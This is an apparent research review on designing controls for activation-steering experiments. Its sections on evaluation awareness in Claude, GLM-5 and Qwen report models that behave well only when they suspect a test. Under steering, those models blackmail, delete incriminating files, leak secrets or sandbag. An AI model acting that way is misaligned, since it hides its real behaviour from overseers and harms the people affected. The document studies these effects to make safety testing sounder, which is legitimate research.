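| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.63 | 6.71 | 24.90 | 30.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.16 | 0.00 | 4.59 | 6.67 |

Random vectors did not make any of the models noticeably more likely to report a change. The rates without a vector come from only 30 prompts, so small differences mean little, but the difference between random and concept vectors is large.

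A random vector's size relative to the activation's norm therefore cannot be the only thing that makes it disruptive. Where it is applied probably matters too. Zou and colleagues changed the activations at one token in the first few layers, which left the other tokens intact and gave the model many layers in which to recover. Kazei changed the activations at the token from which the model produces its answer, just before the output. Srivastav and Jung and colleagues applied their vectors at every token the model wrote, so errors could build up.

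The model's default response may matter as well. In the introspection task, a model that does not identify a disturbance can answer "none", its usual answer when there is no disturbance. In language steering, a disturbed model that falls back to English has changed its behaviour only if it was writing Chinese. The same random vector could therefore seem to steer the model from Chinese to English but have no apparent effect in the other direction. None of these studies varied the position, the dose and the default response separately, so the relative importance of the three is unknown.

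The random vectors also seem to have influenced which position Qwen and Llama named, even though they did not make a report more likely. Zou and colleagues compare the accuracy with 10 per cent, the rate for guessing among ten positions, but a model that mostly answers "none" would score far lower by chance. Among answers that do name a position, a tenth would be right if they were unrelated to the vector, because each position was altered equally often. About 25 per cent of Qwen's position reports and 27 per cent of Llama's were right. Few prompts produced any reports in Qwen, so a handful of them could account for its excess.

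The random control rules out an anomaly detector that responds to size alone. Zou and colleagues argue that it rules out a generic anomaly detector, because such a detector should respond to any large enough change. But, as in the GPT-2 experiments, isotropic noise lies largely in directions that real activations rarely use. A detector of unusual activity in the directions that models do use might miss the random vectors and still catch the concept vectors, without recognising any concept. The comparison also favours the concept vectors because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and dose that suited those vectors, then kept the 300 words that the models located best in preliminary tests, but did not select the random vectors in this way.

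Zou and colleagues' analysis of words that the models located poorly is more informative about structure. Vectors for these words come from the same subtraction as the others and have the same length, so neither size nor a realistic origin can explain why the models missed them. They identified a small group of attention heads that influence whether a model reports a change. These heads responded more strongly to vectors that the models located well than to vectors they located poorly. Restoring the heads' outputs to their values from a run without an added vector made the models answer "none" more often.

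## Steering against evaluation awareness: unrelated vectors as controls

The concept vectors that Zou and colleagues added changed models' reports far more than random vectors of the same length did. A vector made from almost any two sentences might have a similar advantage over random vectors, which makes it hard to interpret a common safety experiment, steering models against evaluation awareness.

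Developers test language models for dangerous behaviour in invented scenarios, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Some models mention this suspicion in their written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that if a model acts on the suspicion without mentioning it, monitoring the model's output will miss it. Testers therefore look for a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested, and subtract it while the model works through the scenario. If the model starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

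The steering could also have damaged the model. Disturbing a model's activations may make it reason less carefully, overlook a warning or lose whatever normally makes it refuse. More misbehaviour is evidence about evaluation awareness only if steering with vectors unrelated to tests does not also cause it.

Steering has worked on a model whose correct deployment behaviour was already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector then made the model act during evaluation as if it were deployed. The researchers knew that this model changed its behaviour when it recognised a test because they had trained it to do so, but nobody knows whether an ordinary model does the same.

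### Random features in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on that model, describes an experiment with 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrast pairs. One, Testing vs. Conversation, contrasted a statement that the assistant was being tested with a statement that it was talking to a user.

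The testers used 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, it mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors at every token made such remarks less common. Subtracting some of them also led to misbehaviour, on at most 8 or 9 per cent of prompts. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random SAE features with the same norm as the tested features. These reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour.

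The control counts against the idea that any push of that size makes the model misbehave. The maximum of 8 or 9 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the highest rate among 14 vectors. Even if all 24 vectors were interchangeable, one of the 14 tested vectors would have the highest rate 58 per cent of the time. The stronger evidence is that several tested vectors caused misbehaviour and none of the ten random features did.

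The random features are a poor match for the four contrast vectors, whose lengths Anthropic did not standardise. They may also disturb the model too little, since steering along SAE directions disturbed Gemma-2-9B much less than steering by the same amount along contrast directions.

The random features also don't show how the tested vectors work. In one scenario, subtracting the Testing vs. Conversation vector led the model to delete incriminating files without discussing the deletion in its reasoning, which is unusual even when the unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that steering may have pushed the model to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning. A control vector chosen to do as much damage as the tested vector, instead of to have the same length, would test the second possibility. Anthropic also could not rule out that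 some vectors combined evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave ethically, though the prompts used to build the contrast vectors do not mention good or bad behaviour.

The effect depended heavily on the scenario. Steering caused misbehaviour on one or a few of the 50 prompts about sabotaging research and on none of the prompts about financial crime. An earlier version of the model, which mentioned tests less often, was more sensitive to the same steering.

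### Unrelated sentences in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a stricter control. The testers built vectors from contrast pairs with a similar sentence structure but no bearing on alignment, such as a sentence about a train arriving at a station and another about it leaving. They call these vectors random, but each has a meaning. They compared several of them with four evaluation-awareness vectors, including Testing vs. Conversation and an average over the prompts from Hua and colleagues.

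They steered every layer at once. A strength of 1.0 corresponded to the average activation norm at the middle layer, and they used 0.1, roughly the highest strength at which garbled output remained negligible. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the additions can accumulate. If the vectors at 20 layers had the same length and direction, they would add up to twice the middle layer's norm, unless the layers in between counteracted them. If their directions were unrelated, the sum would typically be only 0.45 times the norm, because it would grow with the square root of the number of layers.

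Gaussian noise drawn afresh at each layer would therefore push the activations much less in total than a contrast vector that keeps its direction from layer to layer. The train vector is a fairer control because it comes from the same procedure and probably also keeps its direction to some extent. The match is still imperfect because Anthropic preserved each vector's relative lengths across layers, so two vectors with the same length at the middle layer may differ in length elsewhere.

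In automated audits, where another model devises scenarios to probe the model under test, subtracting the Testing vs. Conversation vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). The other awareness vectors and the train-like controls had much smaller effects. In scenarios about blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector, although some vectors greatly reduced how often the model mentioned a test.

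Anthropic gives another possible explanation for the audit result. The model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, and it might do this with real users too. Steering would then remove a safeguard that also works in deployment. The train vector cannot rule this out, because it would not affect the safeguard.

A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua wrote that reducing such remarks to zero in the similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 would give more confidence that steering had also suppressed unspoken awareness. A reply objected that steering might instead make the model less inclined to say anything controversial, so it would still recognise the test without saying so.

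For Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each transcript of the blackmail scenario and counted a transcript as aware if any of the descriptions suggested a test. Steering substantially reduced the share of aware transcripts, but the share remained fairly high. The remaining share is hard to interpret because an oracle that wrongly suggested a test on 2 per cent of tokens would flag 64 per cent of transcripts, assuming its errors were independent.

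### A bookshelf and blackmail in GLM-5

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, whose weights are public, in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. One of their control vectors contrasted putting a book on the bottom shelf with putting it on the top shelf. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (2026) that this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector based on Hua and colleagues' prompts. The model typically committed blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did and often remarked that the scenario was a test.

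Smith's AI-generated news summary doesn't give blackmail rates, vector lengths or the number of control vectors, so it supports only a rough comparison. But even one control vector that changes behaviour undermines the assumption that a vector from an unrelated contrast pair will have no effect.

General damage to the model does not easily explain the result, because reversing the vector's sign reversed the effect. The team also tested mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not severely impaired the model. Even a modest component along the gradient of the score that determines whether the model blackmails or holds back could give the book vector a large effect, which would reverse with the vector's sign.

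A contrast vector is much more likely than Gaussian noise to have such a component. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, but contrast vectors and the gradient lie within the same 100 dimensions. A typical contrast vector with no special relation to the gradient then has a cosine of about 0.1 with it, compared with 0.016 for Gaussian noise, so at equal length it moves the score about six times as far. The awareness vector has this advantage over noise whether or not evaluation awareness affects blackmail, so it can exceed the effect of noise much more easily than the effect of the book vector.

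Gaussian noise is a better control when an experiment needs a perturbation with no content. *Steering Awareness* (2025) used 50 noise vectors per model to test whether models that report injected concepts would correctly report none.

The book vector may be a poor control because it has content of its own. "Top" and "bottom" suggest rank and quality as well as position, and a model may connect these with being judged. The vector also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned a test, so it may have affected blackmail by changing evaluation awareness. If so, the result is compatible with the idea that awareness restrains the model, but it still shows that researchers cannot infer what a vector does from the sentences they used to make it.

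One could check this by removing the part of the book vector that lies along the awareness vector, restoring the vector's original length and repeating the experiment. If the effect disappeared, the overlap would probably explain it. If it persisted, either the book vector has its effect through something other than the overlap, or the awareness vector doesn't accurately capture how the model represents evaluation awareness.

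Using many unrelated pairs also reduces the influence of any one pair's meaning, but averaging their effects can hide how large they are. Suppose four control vectors change the blackmail rate by 30, −30, 20 and −20 percentage points. The average is zero, so a tested vector with an effect of 25 points would look large, even though two of the four controls had larger effects. The choice of which sentence in an unrelated pair counts as positive is arbitrary, so it makes more sense to compare the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs.

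The GLM-5 results also did not fit a simple account of evaluation awareness. Smith reports that stronger steering did not always have a larger effect. A single vector could make the model mention tests less often and also make it less likely to misbehave when it did not mention one. In preliminary experiments, vectors that changed the model's interpretation of the test's purpose were at least as effective as vectors that steered against awareness itself. The AISI team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably detected real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but thinks more work is needed to be confident in them.

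The book vector's effect also matters when interpreting experiments that compare steering only with no steering. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left a measure of self-preservation nearly unchanged. Steering the opposite way lowered it from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, while the share of responses with words suggesting awareness rose from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent. Those additional responses could account for at most 4.4 of the 16.8 points. The rest could come from unspoken awareness or from an effect like the book vector's in GLM-5. The small effect of suppression is unsurprising, since few responses showed any awareness to suppress.

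A model may also notice the steering and take it as a sign of a test. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* steered Gemma-3-27B towards different concepts and measured how strongly each appeared in the output and how often the model identified the injected concept. For "garlic", almost every setting with a clear effect had a detection rate above 90 per cent. For "silk", one setting had an effectiveness score of 48.2 per cent and a detection rate of zero. The detection test started the model's answer with a statement that it had noticed something, so these rates may not show what a model notices unprompted, but they suggest that unrelated vectors with equally strong effects can differ greatly in how noticeable they are.

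### Steering towards an automated grader

In *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* (2026), researchers gave 270 pairs of prompts to Qwen3.6-27B. In each pair, one prompt stated that a script would check the answer, and the other stated that a person would evaluate it. The researchers then added the mean difference in activations at layer 36 while the model generated text. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to let someone die or to leak company secrets in fictional scenarios, while steering towards the person made it less willing.

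A reader repeated some of the tests and added a Gaussian vector of the same norm. The table shows results for steering at strengths −0.3 and +0.3. For the grader vector, positive values point towards the script. The reward-hacking gap measures how much the model favours its grading instructions over its answer's general quality. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

| Measure | Grader vector, −0.3 | Grader vector, +0.3 | Gaussian vector, −0.3 | Gaussian vector, +0.3 |
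|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal choice | 14% | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Leaking secrets | 34% | 92% | 94% | 48% |
| Reward-hacking gap | 5 | 32 | 17 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 88.1% | 79.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% |

The grader vector had a clearly larger effect than the Gaussian one on reward hacking and TruthfulQA. For leaking secrets, reversing the grader vector changed the rate by 58 points, while reversing the Gaussian vector, a single random direction, changed it by 46, about four-fifths as much. The leaking result is therefore weak evidence that the model associates automated grading with misconduct.

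Steering seems to have had both a general and a specific effect on how often the model made the lethal choice. At strength 0.1, the rate averaged over the two signs was 71 per cent for the grader vector and 69 per cent for the Gaussian vector. At strength 0.3, the averages fell to 49 and 45 per cent, so larger pushes seem to have made the lethal choice less common whatever their direction. The difference between the two signs at strength 0.3 was 70 points for the grader vector and 18 for the Gaussian vector, which is better evidence of an effect specific to the grader vector. However, one Gaussian vector is too few to tell how unusual a difference of 70 points would be.

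The reader also noticed that the prompts differed in both the grader and the criterion, since a script checked whether an answer was correct while a person judged how good it was. To separate these differences, the reader took a direction for each and removed its overlap with the other. At strength 0.3, reversing the correctness-versus-quality direction changed the leaking rate from 38 to 92 per cent, while reversing the script-versus-person direction changed it only from 82 to 90. For the reward-hacking gap, script versus person mattered more. Unlike the Gaussian vector, this comparison helps identify which part of the contrast was responsible.

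The original researchers also tried a related contrast, between a prompt that promised a human grader and one that did not mention grading. Steering away from the human grader along this direction did not increase misbehaviour in the fictional scenarios, so the earlier effect seems to require steering towards the automated grader. Another reader suggested comparing the grader vector with "top shelf" and "bottom shelf", and the researchers agreed that they should add such baselines.

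### A direction that detects tests without controlling the response

Evaluation awareness could also lead a model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly to hide its abilities. Anthropic found that subtracting the awareness vectors did not significantly change Claude Opus 4.6's scores on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign of sandbagging. In June 2026, an independent researcher studied sandbagging more directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the criteria for success before seeing the relevant data.

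The researcher first needed a direction that separates prompts presenting a question as part of an evaluation from prompts presenting it as ordinary use, or deployment. A direction that only tracked multiple-choice formatting could appear to do this, so the researcher wrote each question in both a benchmark format and a natural one, and presented each version once as evaluation and once as deployment. The direction was the difference between the mean activations for the two presentations. The researcher measured how well it separated them using AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation prompt scores higher than a random deployment prompt. Guessing would give 0.5.

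On new wordings with matched formats, the direction scored about 0.81, while controls such as random directions and prompt length reached about 0.64. The direction's score depended heavily on the layer. Layer 24 scored about 0.99 on familiar wordings but only 0.635 on new ones, probably because its direction had picked up particular phrases. Layer 12 scored 0.898 on new wordings and was the main layer for steering under a rule set in advance.

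The researcher then prompted the model to underperform on 300 multiple-choice questions and added the direction at nine strengths from −2 to +2. If a sense of being tested drives sandbagging, accuracy should fall as steering moves the model towards evaluation. It fell by 1.77 percentage points across the range, or about five questions. The researcher's criteria were a change of at least 5 points, a fairly steady trend and a larger effect than 24 random directions of the same norm. The random comparison gave p = 0.20, meaning roughly a fifth of the random directions had at least as large an effect as the tested one.

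At layer 24, accuracy rose by 11.3 points, the opposite of the prediction. Comparing this change with the effects of the random directions gave p = 1.0, and the researcher concluded that steering there disturbed the model about as much as noise. Without the prediction and the control, the change could easily have been mistaken for a finding. But the p-value alone does not show how large the random effects were. If the test counted only changes in the predicted direction, a large change the other way would give a p-value near 1 even if every random direction had almost no effect.

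The result at layer 12 could also be due to weak steering. On harmless prompts, the strongest steering changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of only about 0.001, which is like moving one of two equally likely tokens from 50 to about 52 per cent. The researcher therefore limits the conclusion to the strengths tested and plans to try ±3 and ±4. A useful comparison would be a direction already known to make the model underperform. If that direction worked at the same strength, the failure of the evaluation direction would be much more informative.

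The result is also limited because the researcher prompted the model to underperform, so it did not need to recognise a test first. In Hua and colleagues' model, the behaviour depended on recognising an evaluation, and steering changed it. The Llama result shows that a direction can carry information about whether a prompt looks like a test without having much influence on sandbagging at these doses. It does not show whether the direction would matter in a model whose sandbagging depends on recognising a test.

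The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would sandbag, with an AUROC of 0.54 at layer 24. Part of the difficulty was deciding which wrong answers were deliberate. One method counted a question as sandbagged if the model answered it correctly when asked honestly and wrongly when told to underperform. The other added noise to the model's weights and checked whether the right answer returned. The two methods agreed on only 82 of 153 questions, so even a direction that controlled sandbagging might have failed to predict one method's labels.

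## Optimised directions that work through pathways the model does not normally use

The evaluation direction in Llama carried information but had little influence on sandbagging. Pushing an activation along some other directions changes the output, even though activations hardly vary along them on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an optimiser can combine a direction of each kind into one that seems to control a concept. The combined direction can outperform every random control and still mislead researchers about how the model works.

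### A worked example

The method they studied is patching along a direction. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, giving activations h and h′, and moves h along a unit vector v until its component along v matches that of h′. The result is

h + [v · (h′ − h)] v.

Suppose a concept takes the value 1 or −1, and a network computes three numbers, c, n and m. On ordinary inputs, c and n both equal the concept's value, and m is always 0. The output is c + m. Makelov and colleagues would call n causally disconnected, because it tracks the concept but does not affect the output, and m dormant, because it can affect the output but does not vary on ordinary inputs.

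The base input has the concept at 1, so (c, n, m) = (1, 1, 0) and the output is 1. The patch comes from an input with the concept at −1, where (c, n, m) = (−1, −1, 0).

| What is patched | (c, n, m) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| n | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| m | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Both n and m | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (n + m)/√2 | (1, 0, −1) | 0 |
| c | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |

Patching along (n + m)/√2 changes the component in that direction from 1/√2 to −1/√2. This fall of √2 lowers n and m by 1 each, so the difference in n has also changed m. The output changes even though c, which normally carries the concept to the output, stays the same. If m had an output weight of 2, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the output would be −1, the same as after patching c.

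Random controls cannot detect this. Suppose n and m belong to one layer and c bypasses it. Within the layer, the difference between the two activations, Δ, is perpendicular to the output's gradient, g, so patching the whole layer has no effect. But patching along v changes the output by (v · g)(v · Δ), which is largest, at |g||Δ|/2, when v lies halfway between g and Δ. In a layer with 3,072 entries, a random vector of the same length typically has only 1/39 of this patch's effect. The realistic baselines from the GPT-2 experiments would not detect it either, because differences between real activations contain no m.

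### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that in GPT-2 small, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feedforward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seems to contribute very little.

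They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the names were in the other order. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of layer 8's feedforward network and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on new names and sentence templates. The table shows the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that each patch removed, followed by the share of answers that switched to the wrong name. If a patch removed more than 100 per cent of the lead, the wrong name was ahead on average.

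| What is patched | Feedforward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| Trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
| Ignored part alone | 0% / 0.0% | 13.9% / 0.4% |

The feedforward part turns 3,072 hidden entries into 768 outputs, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations do not affect its output. The trained direction's component in those dimensions does nothing alone, but removing it cut the direction's effect from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. This component and the rest of the direction had nearly equal lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, and the two name orders differed much more along this component. Patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. These results all fit the worked example.

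The residual-stream direction passed the same check. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the later heads' attention between the names, and the heads known to produce the signal write to it. But this case needed a known circuit. At least one later component reads each direction in the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three name-copying heads do not read.

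In a further control, Makelov and colleagues used random weights instead of random directions. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of a simulated feedforward layer with random weights, then added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the right name's lead even more than the original direction had. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so the effect depends more on where the layer is than on what it has learned. The researchers expect similar directions in most feedforward layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

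### Facts in GPT-2 XL

They also trained directions so that patching along them from a prompt about the Colosseum would make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches often worked, but removing the ignored part of each direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole feedforward activation had a negligible effect.

The finding also matters for ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one feedforward layer's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. They scored each change by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. Without the ignored part, every score was below 0.001. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

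### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". When they reproduced the name-order result, intervening in the residual stream changed about 70 per cent of answers, and intervening in the feedforward part changed 4 per cent. They regard 4 per cent as a failure to find anything in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of the answers right. They also object to measuring the right name's lead, since a fall in that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the lead without changing the answer.

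Makelov and colleagues argued that several components usually share a signal, so removing nearly half of the lead through one component is substantial. The low switching rate limits how important the effect is, but it doesn't explain why one direction removes 46.7 per cent of the lead when the whole activation removes none.

The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the other prompt's answer. The experiment still shows that a successful patch is not enough to locate a fact, but it is weak evidence about directions trained on many facts and tested on new ones.

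Wu and colleagues also show that removing the ignored part can lead to a correct explanation being rejected. In the toy network, an input x gives the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The third entry carries the input to the output, so (0, 0, 1) should count as the right direction. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5 with the full direction, but only to 1.8 with the remainder, which is 20 per cent of the effect.

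That loss depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, the remainder gives the full output of 5. But rescaling gives the same result for the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, because only one direction remains in this network once the ignored part is removed. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. The check therefore fails in the toy network either way. It is more informative in GPT-2's feedforward part, where 768 dimensions remain, but it should not be relied on alone.

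An unused pathway can also be described in more than one way. In the worked example, patching along (n − m)/√2 raises m to 1, while patching along (n + m)/√2 lowers it to −1. One could say that the layer plays no part in the task, or that it contains two influences that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in so many layers, and the experiment with random weights supports this view.

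The two sides agree on the algebra, the main measurements and the value of the residual-stream direction. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at the ICLR conference. The two sides still disagree about what an intervention should explain. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues want to know how the model reaches its answer when nobody intervenes.

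### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned the comparison with the whole activation into a general test. Copying the whole activation from one run to another involves no training, so its effect shows what the model itself passes on at that point. If θ is the angle between g and Δ, the best single direction has, to first order,

(1 + 1/cos θ)/2

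times the effect of the whole activation. At the last activation before the output, the median angle was 79.7 degrees in tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of 3.3. The worked example is the extreme case of 90 degrees, where the whole activation has no effect but the best direction still does.

They trained DAS at this last activation in 14 models. With its usual loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, the direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed the loss to match the whole activation's effect, the direction's effect was typically within 3 per cent of it, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

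The experiments covered 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence position in six smaller models. At 4,300 of these, the trained direction changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another position. Most of these effects were small. The median was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input, and nine in ten were below 43 per cent.

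Training is not needed to find a direction with a larger effect than the whole activation. With the name task excluded, the difference between class means had 0.88 times the whole activation's total effect across these sites, and the mean gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times, as expected from the geometry.

These sites were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended patching because the problem should be rarer. Much of the effect came through attention, as a trained direction can make later tokens attend to a token they would otherwise mostly ignore. At the 4,300 sites, holding attention fixed removed 75 per cent of the total effect.

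Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation can still miss a misleading direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. A larger effect also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, since the residual-stream direction that they validated in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7 versus 123.6 per cent).

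Another safeguard is to choose directions differently. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, instead of those with the largest effect. That criterion would reject the split into (n + m)/√2 and (n − m)/√2, because m is always 0 on real data, which means either coordinate reveals the other. Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS loss to keep patched activations close to natural ones. The activations became more natural and accuracy did not fall, but the researchers caution that hidden pathways could still exist.

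### Structure that is present and structure in use

Most attacks add a vector instead of patching, which makes an unused pathway easier to exploit because an attacker can subtract 1 from m directly, without needing n. Removing the ignored part of such a vector doesn't change its effect, so the attack passes that check even if it works entirely through m. MELBO's untargeted search could find m in the same way.

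Unoptimised vectors can also work through pathways the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network and added the mean difference between classes A and B to two activations from class B. The network then assigned both to class A. The first changed class through a hidden unit that ordinary examples of class A also activate, but the second did so through a unit that no ordinary example activates.

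An unnatural activation does not prove that an optimised direction works through pathways the model does not normally use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost always creates an activation that no prompt could produce exactly. Many such changes may be harmless. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94 per cent of activation space consists of directions with no effect on the output, so very different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

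A successful attack can therefore support either of two claims. The first is that the attack exploits a real property of the weights. In the worked example, m has an output weight of 1, so lowering m by 1 lowers the output by 1 on any input. This property matters to anyone defending the model against people who can edit its activations.

The other claim is that the attack exploits structure the model uses on ordinary inputs. A researcher can test this by holding the relevant quantity at its average while the model processes such inputs. Holding m at 0 changes nothing, but holding c at 0 makes the output 0 for both values of the concept. The model therefore uses c but not m on ordinary inputs.

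A single attack can rely on the model's normal pathways in some layers but not in others. In GPT-2 small, the patch to the feedforward part changed the signal that later heads use to choose a name. Those heads also use that signal on ordinary sentences, but the feedforward part normally contributes little to it.

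## What the cases share, and how to design and report the controls

The misleading direction in GPT-2 small would easily have beaten random vectors, and most of the vectors in the other cases did beat them. But interpreting each result required a different comparison. The table gives the most informative one for each of the eight cases.

| Perturbation | What the comparison held equal | Explanation ruled out | Explanation left |
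|---|---|---|---|
| Vector optimised to force a random string | Nothing, but guessing would get only 0.002% of tokens right | Luck | Enough adjustable numbers to force almost any output |
| Image attack predicted from overlapping class vectors | Networks and images, with blur and noise in place of the attack | General fragility of narrow networks | Resemblance between classes, which could cause both the overlap and the errors |
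| Error of a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2 | Length and the covariance of real activations | Length alone | Sensitivity to any direction along which activations vary |
| Rotation towards concept directions and their mixtures | Angle, final length and the averaging of activation differences | Size and realism | Partly cancelling effects, or robustness that has nothing to do with features |
| Correction that undoes a wrong answer | Length of the edit, length of the result and the right answer's letter | Any push of that size | A stronger preference for the right letter, or an answer carried over from the original question |
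| Vector that switches language or disrupts agents | Length, layer and tokens | Size alone, in most settings | The model's default response, general damage, or a setting chosen to suit the vector |
| Vector that suppresses evaluation awareness | Method of construction | General damage, for the most part | Any push with a meaning |
| Trained direction in a layer that contributes little to the task | Inputs and layer, with the whole activation copied instead | The layer's normal contribution | A pathway that ordinary inputs leave idle |

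Isotropic noise did not settle any of these cases. For steering vectors, the most informative controls were made by nearly the same procedure as the tested vector, but without the one ingredient the claim was about. For example, random-difference directions left out the concept, and the bookshelf vector in GLM-5 left out any mention of tests.

### Matching the control to the explanation

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
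|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise of the same length | Size | An ordinary gradient, or a push in directions that real activations use |
| Covariance-matched or random-difference directions | Realism | Any push with a meaning |
| Orthogonal directions, and donors from other inputs | Specific content | Whether the model already had the content or the edit supplied it |
| Untargeted attack with the same search and length limit | Optimisation in general | Why some targets are easier to reach than others |
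| Vectors from unrelated contrast pairs | Any meaningful push | Accidental overlap with the tested concept |
| Off-target tasks and checks for broken output | General damage | Damage that the chosen tasks do not measure |
| Holding a component at its average on ordinary inputs | A pathway the model does not normally use | Other routes to the same behaviour |

Even a control of the right kind can differ from the tested vector in some irrelevant way. When Hu and colleagues compared corrections with donors, they used a formula that matches the length of the resulting activation as well as that of the edit. Let h be the original activation, e the vector of length 1 along h, u the tested edit and d any control direction. Write d⊥ for the part of d perpendicular to e. The control edit is

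v = (u · e)e + |u − (u · e)e| d⊥/|d⊥|.

The formula keeps the part of the edit u that lies along the activation h. It replaces the rest with an equally long vector along the part of the control direction d that is perpendicular to h. For example, if h = (10, 0, 0), u = (−3, 4, 0) and d = (1, 0, 2), the formula gives v = (−3, 0, 4), which has length 5, like u. Adding either u or v to h gives an activation of length 8.1. Rescaling d to length 5 and adding that to h would give an activation of length 13.0.

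Rounding can make matched lengths differ. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.01 to an entry of 10 changes nothing. Hu and colleagues therefore checked the lengths after rounding. The largest mismatches were 0.37 per cent for the edits and 0.14 per cent for the resulting activations, within the 1 per cent tolerance they had set.

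Noise is also a poor control for a repair if it breaks the model. Hu and colleagues found that in Gemma 4 31B, random vectors of matched length strongly disrupted answers that had been correct. Such vectors may fail to repair a wrong answer because they do too much damage.

Unrelated vectors are especially useful as controls when a claim links two behaviours. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that a sycophancy vector raised the average success rate of seven jailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A conciseness vector also raised it, so the result does not show that sycophancy in particular weakens refusal. A further test of such side effects is to remove the part of a vector that overlaps with refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that this reduced the loss of safety but did not eliminate it, so the overlap explained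 only part of the loss.

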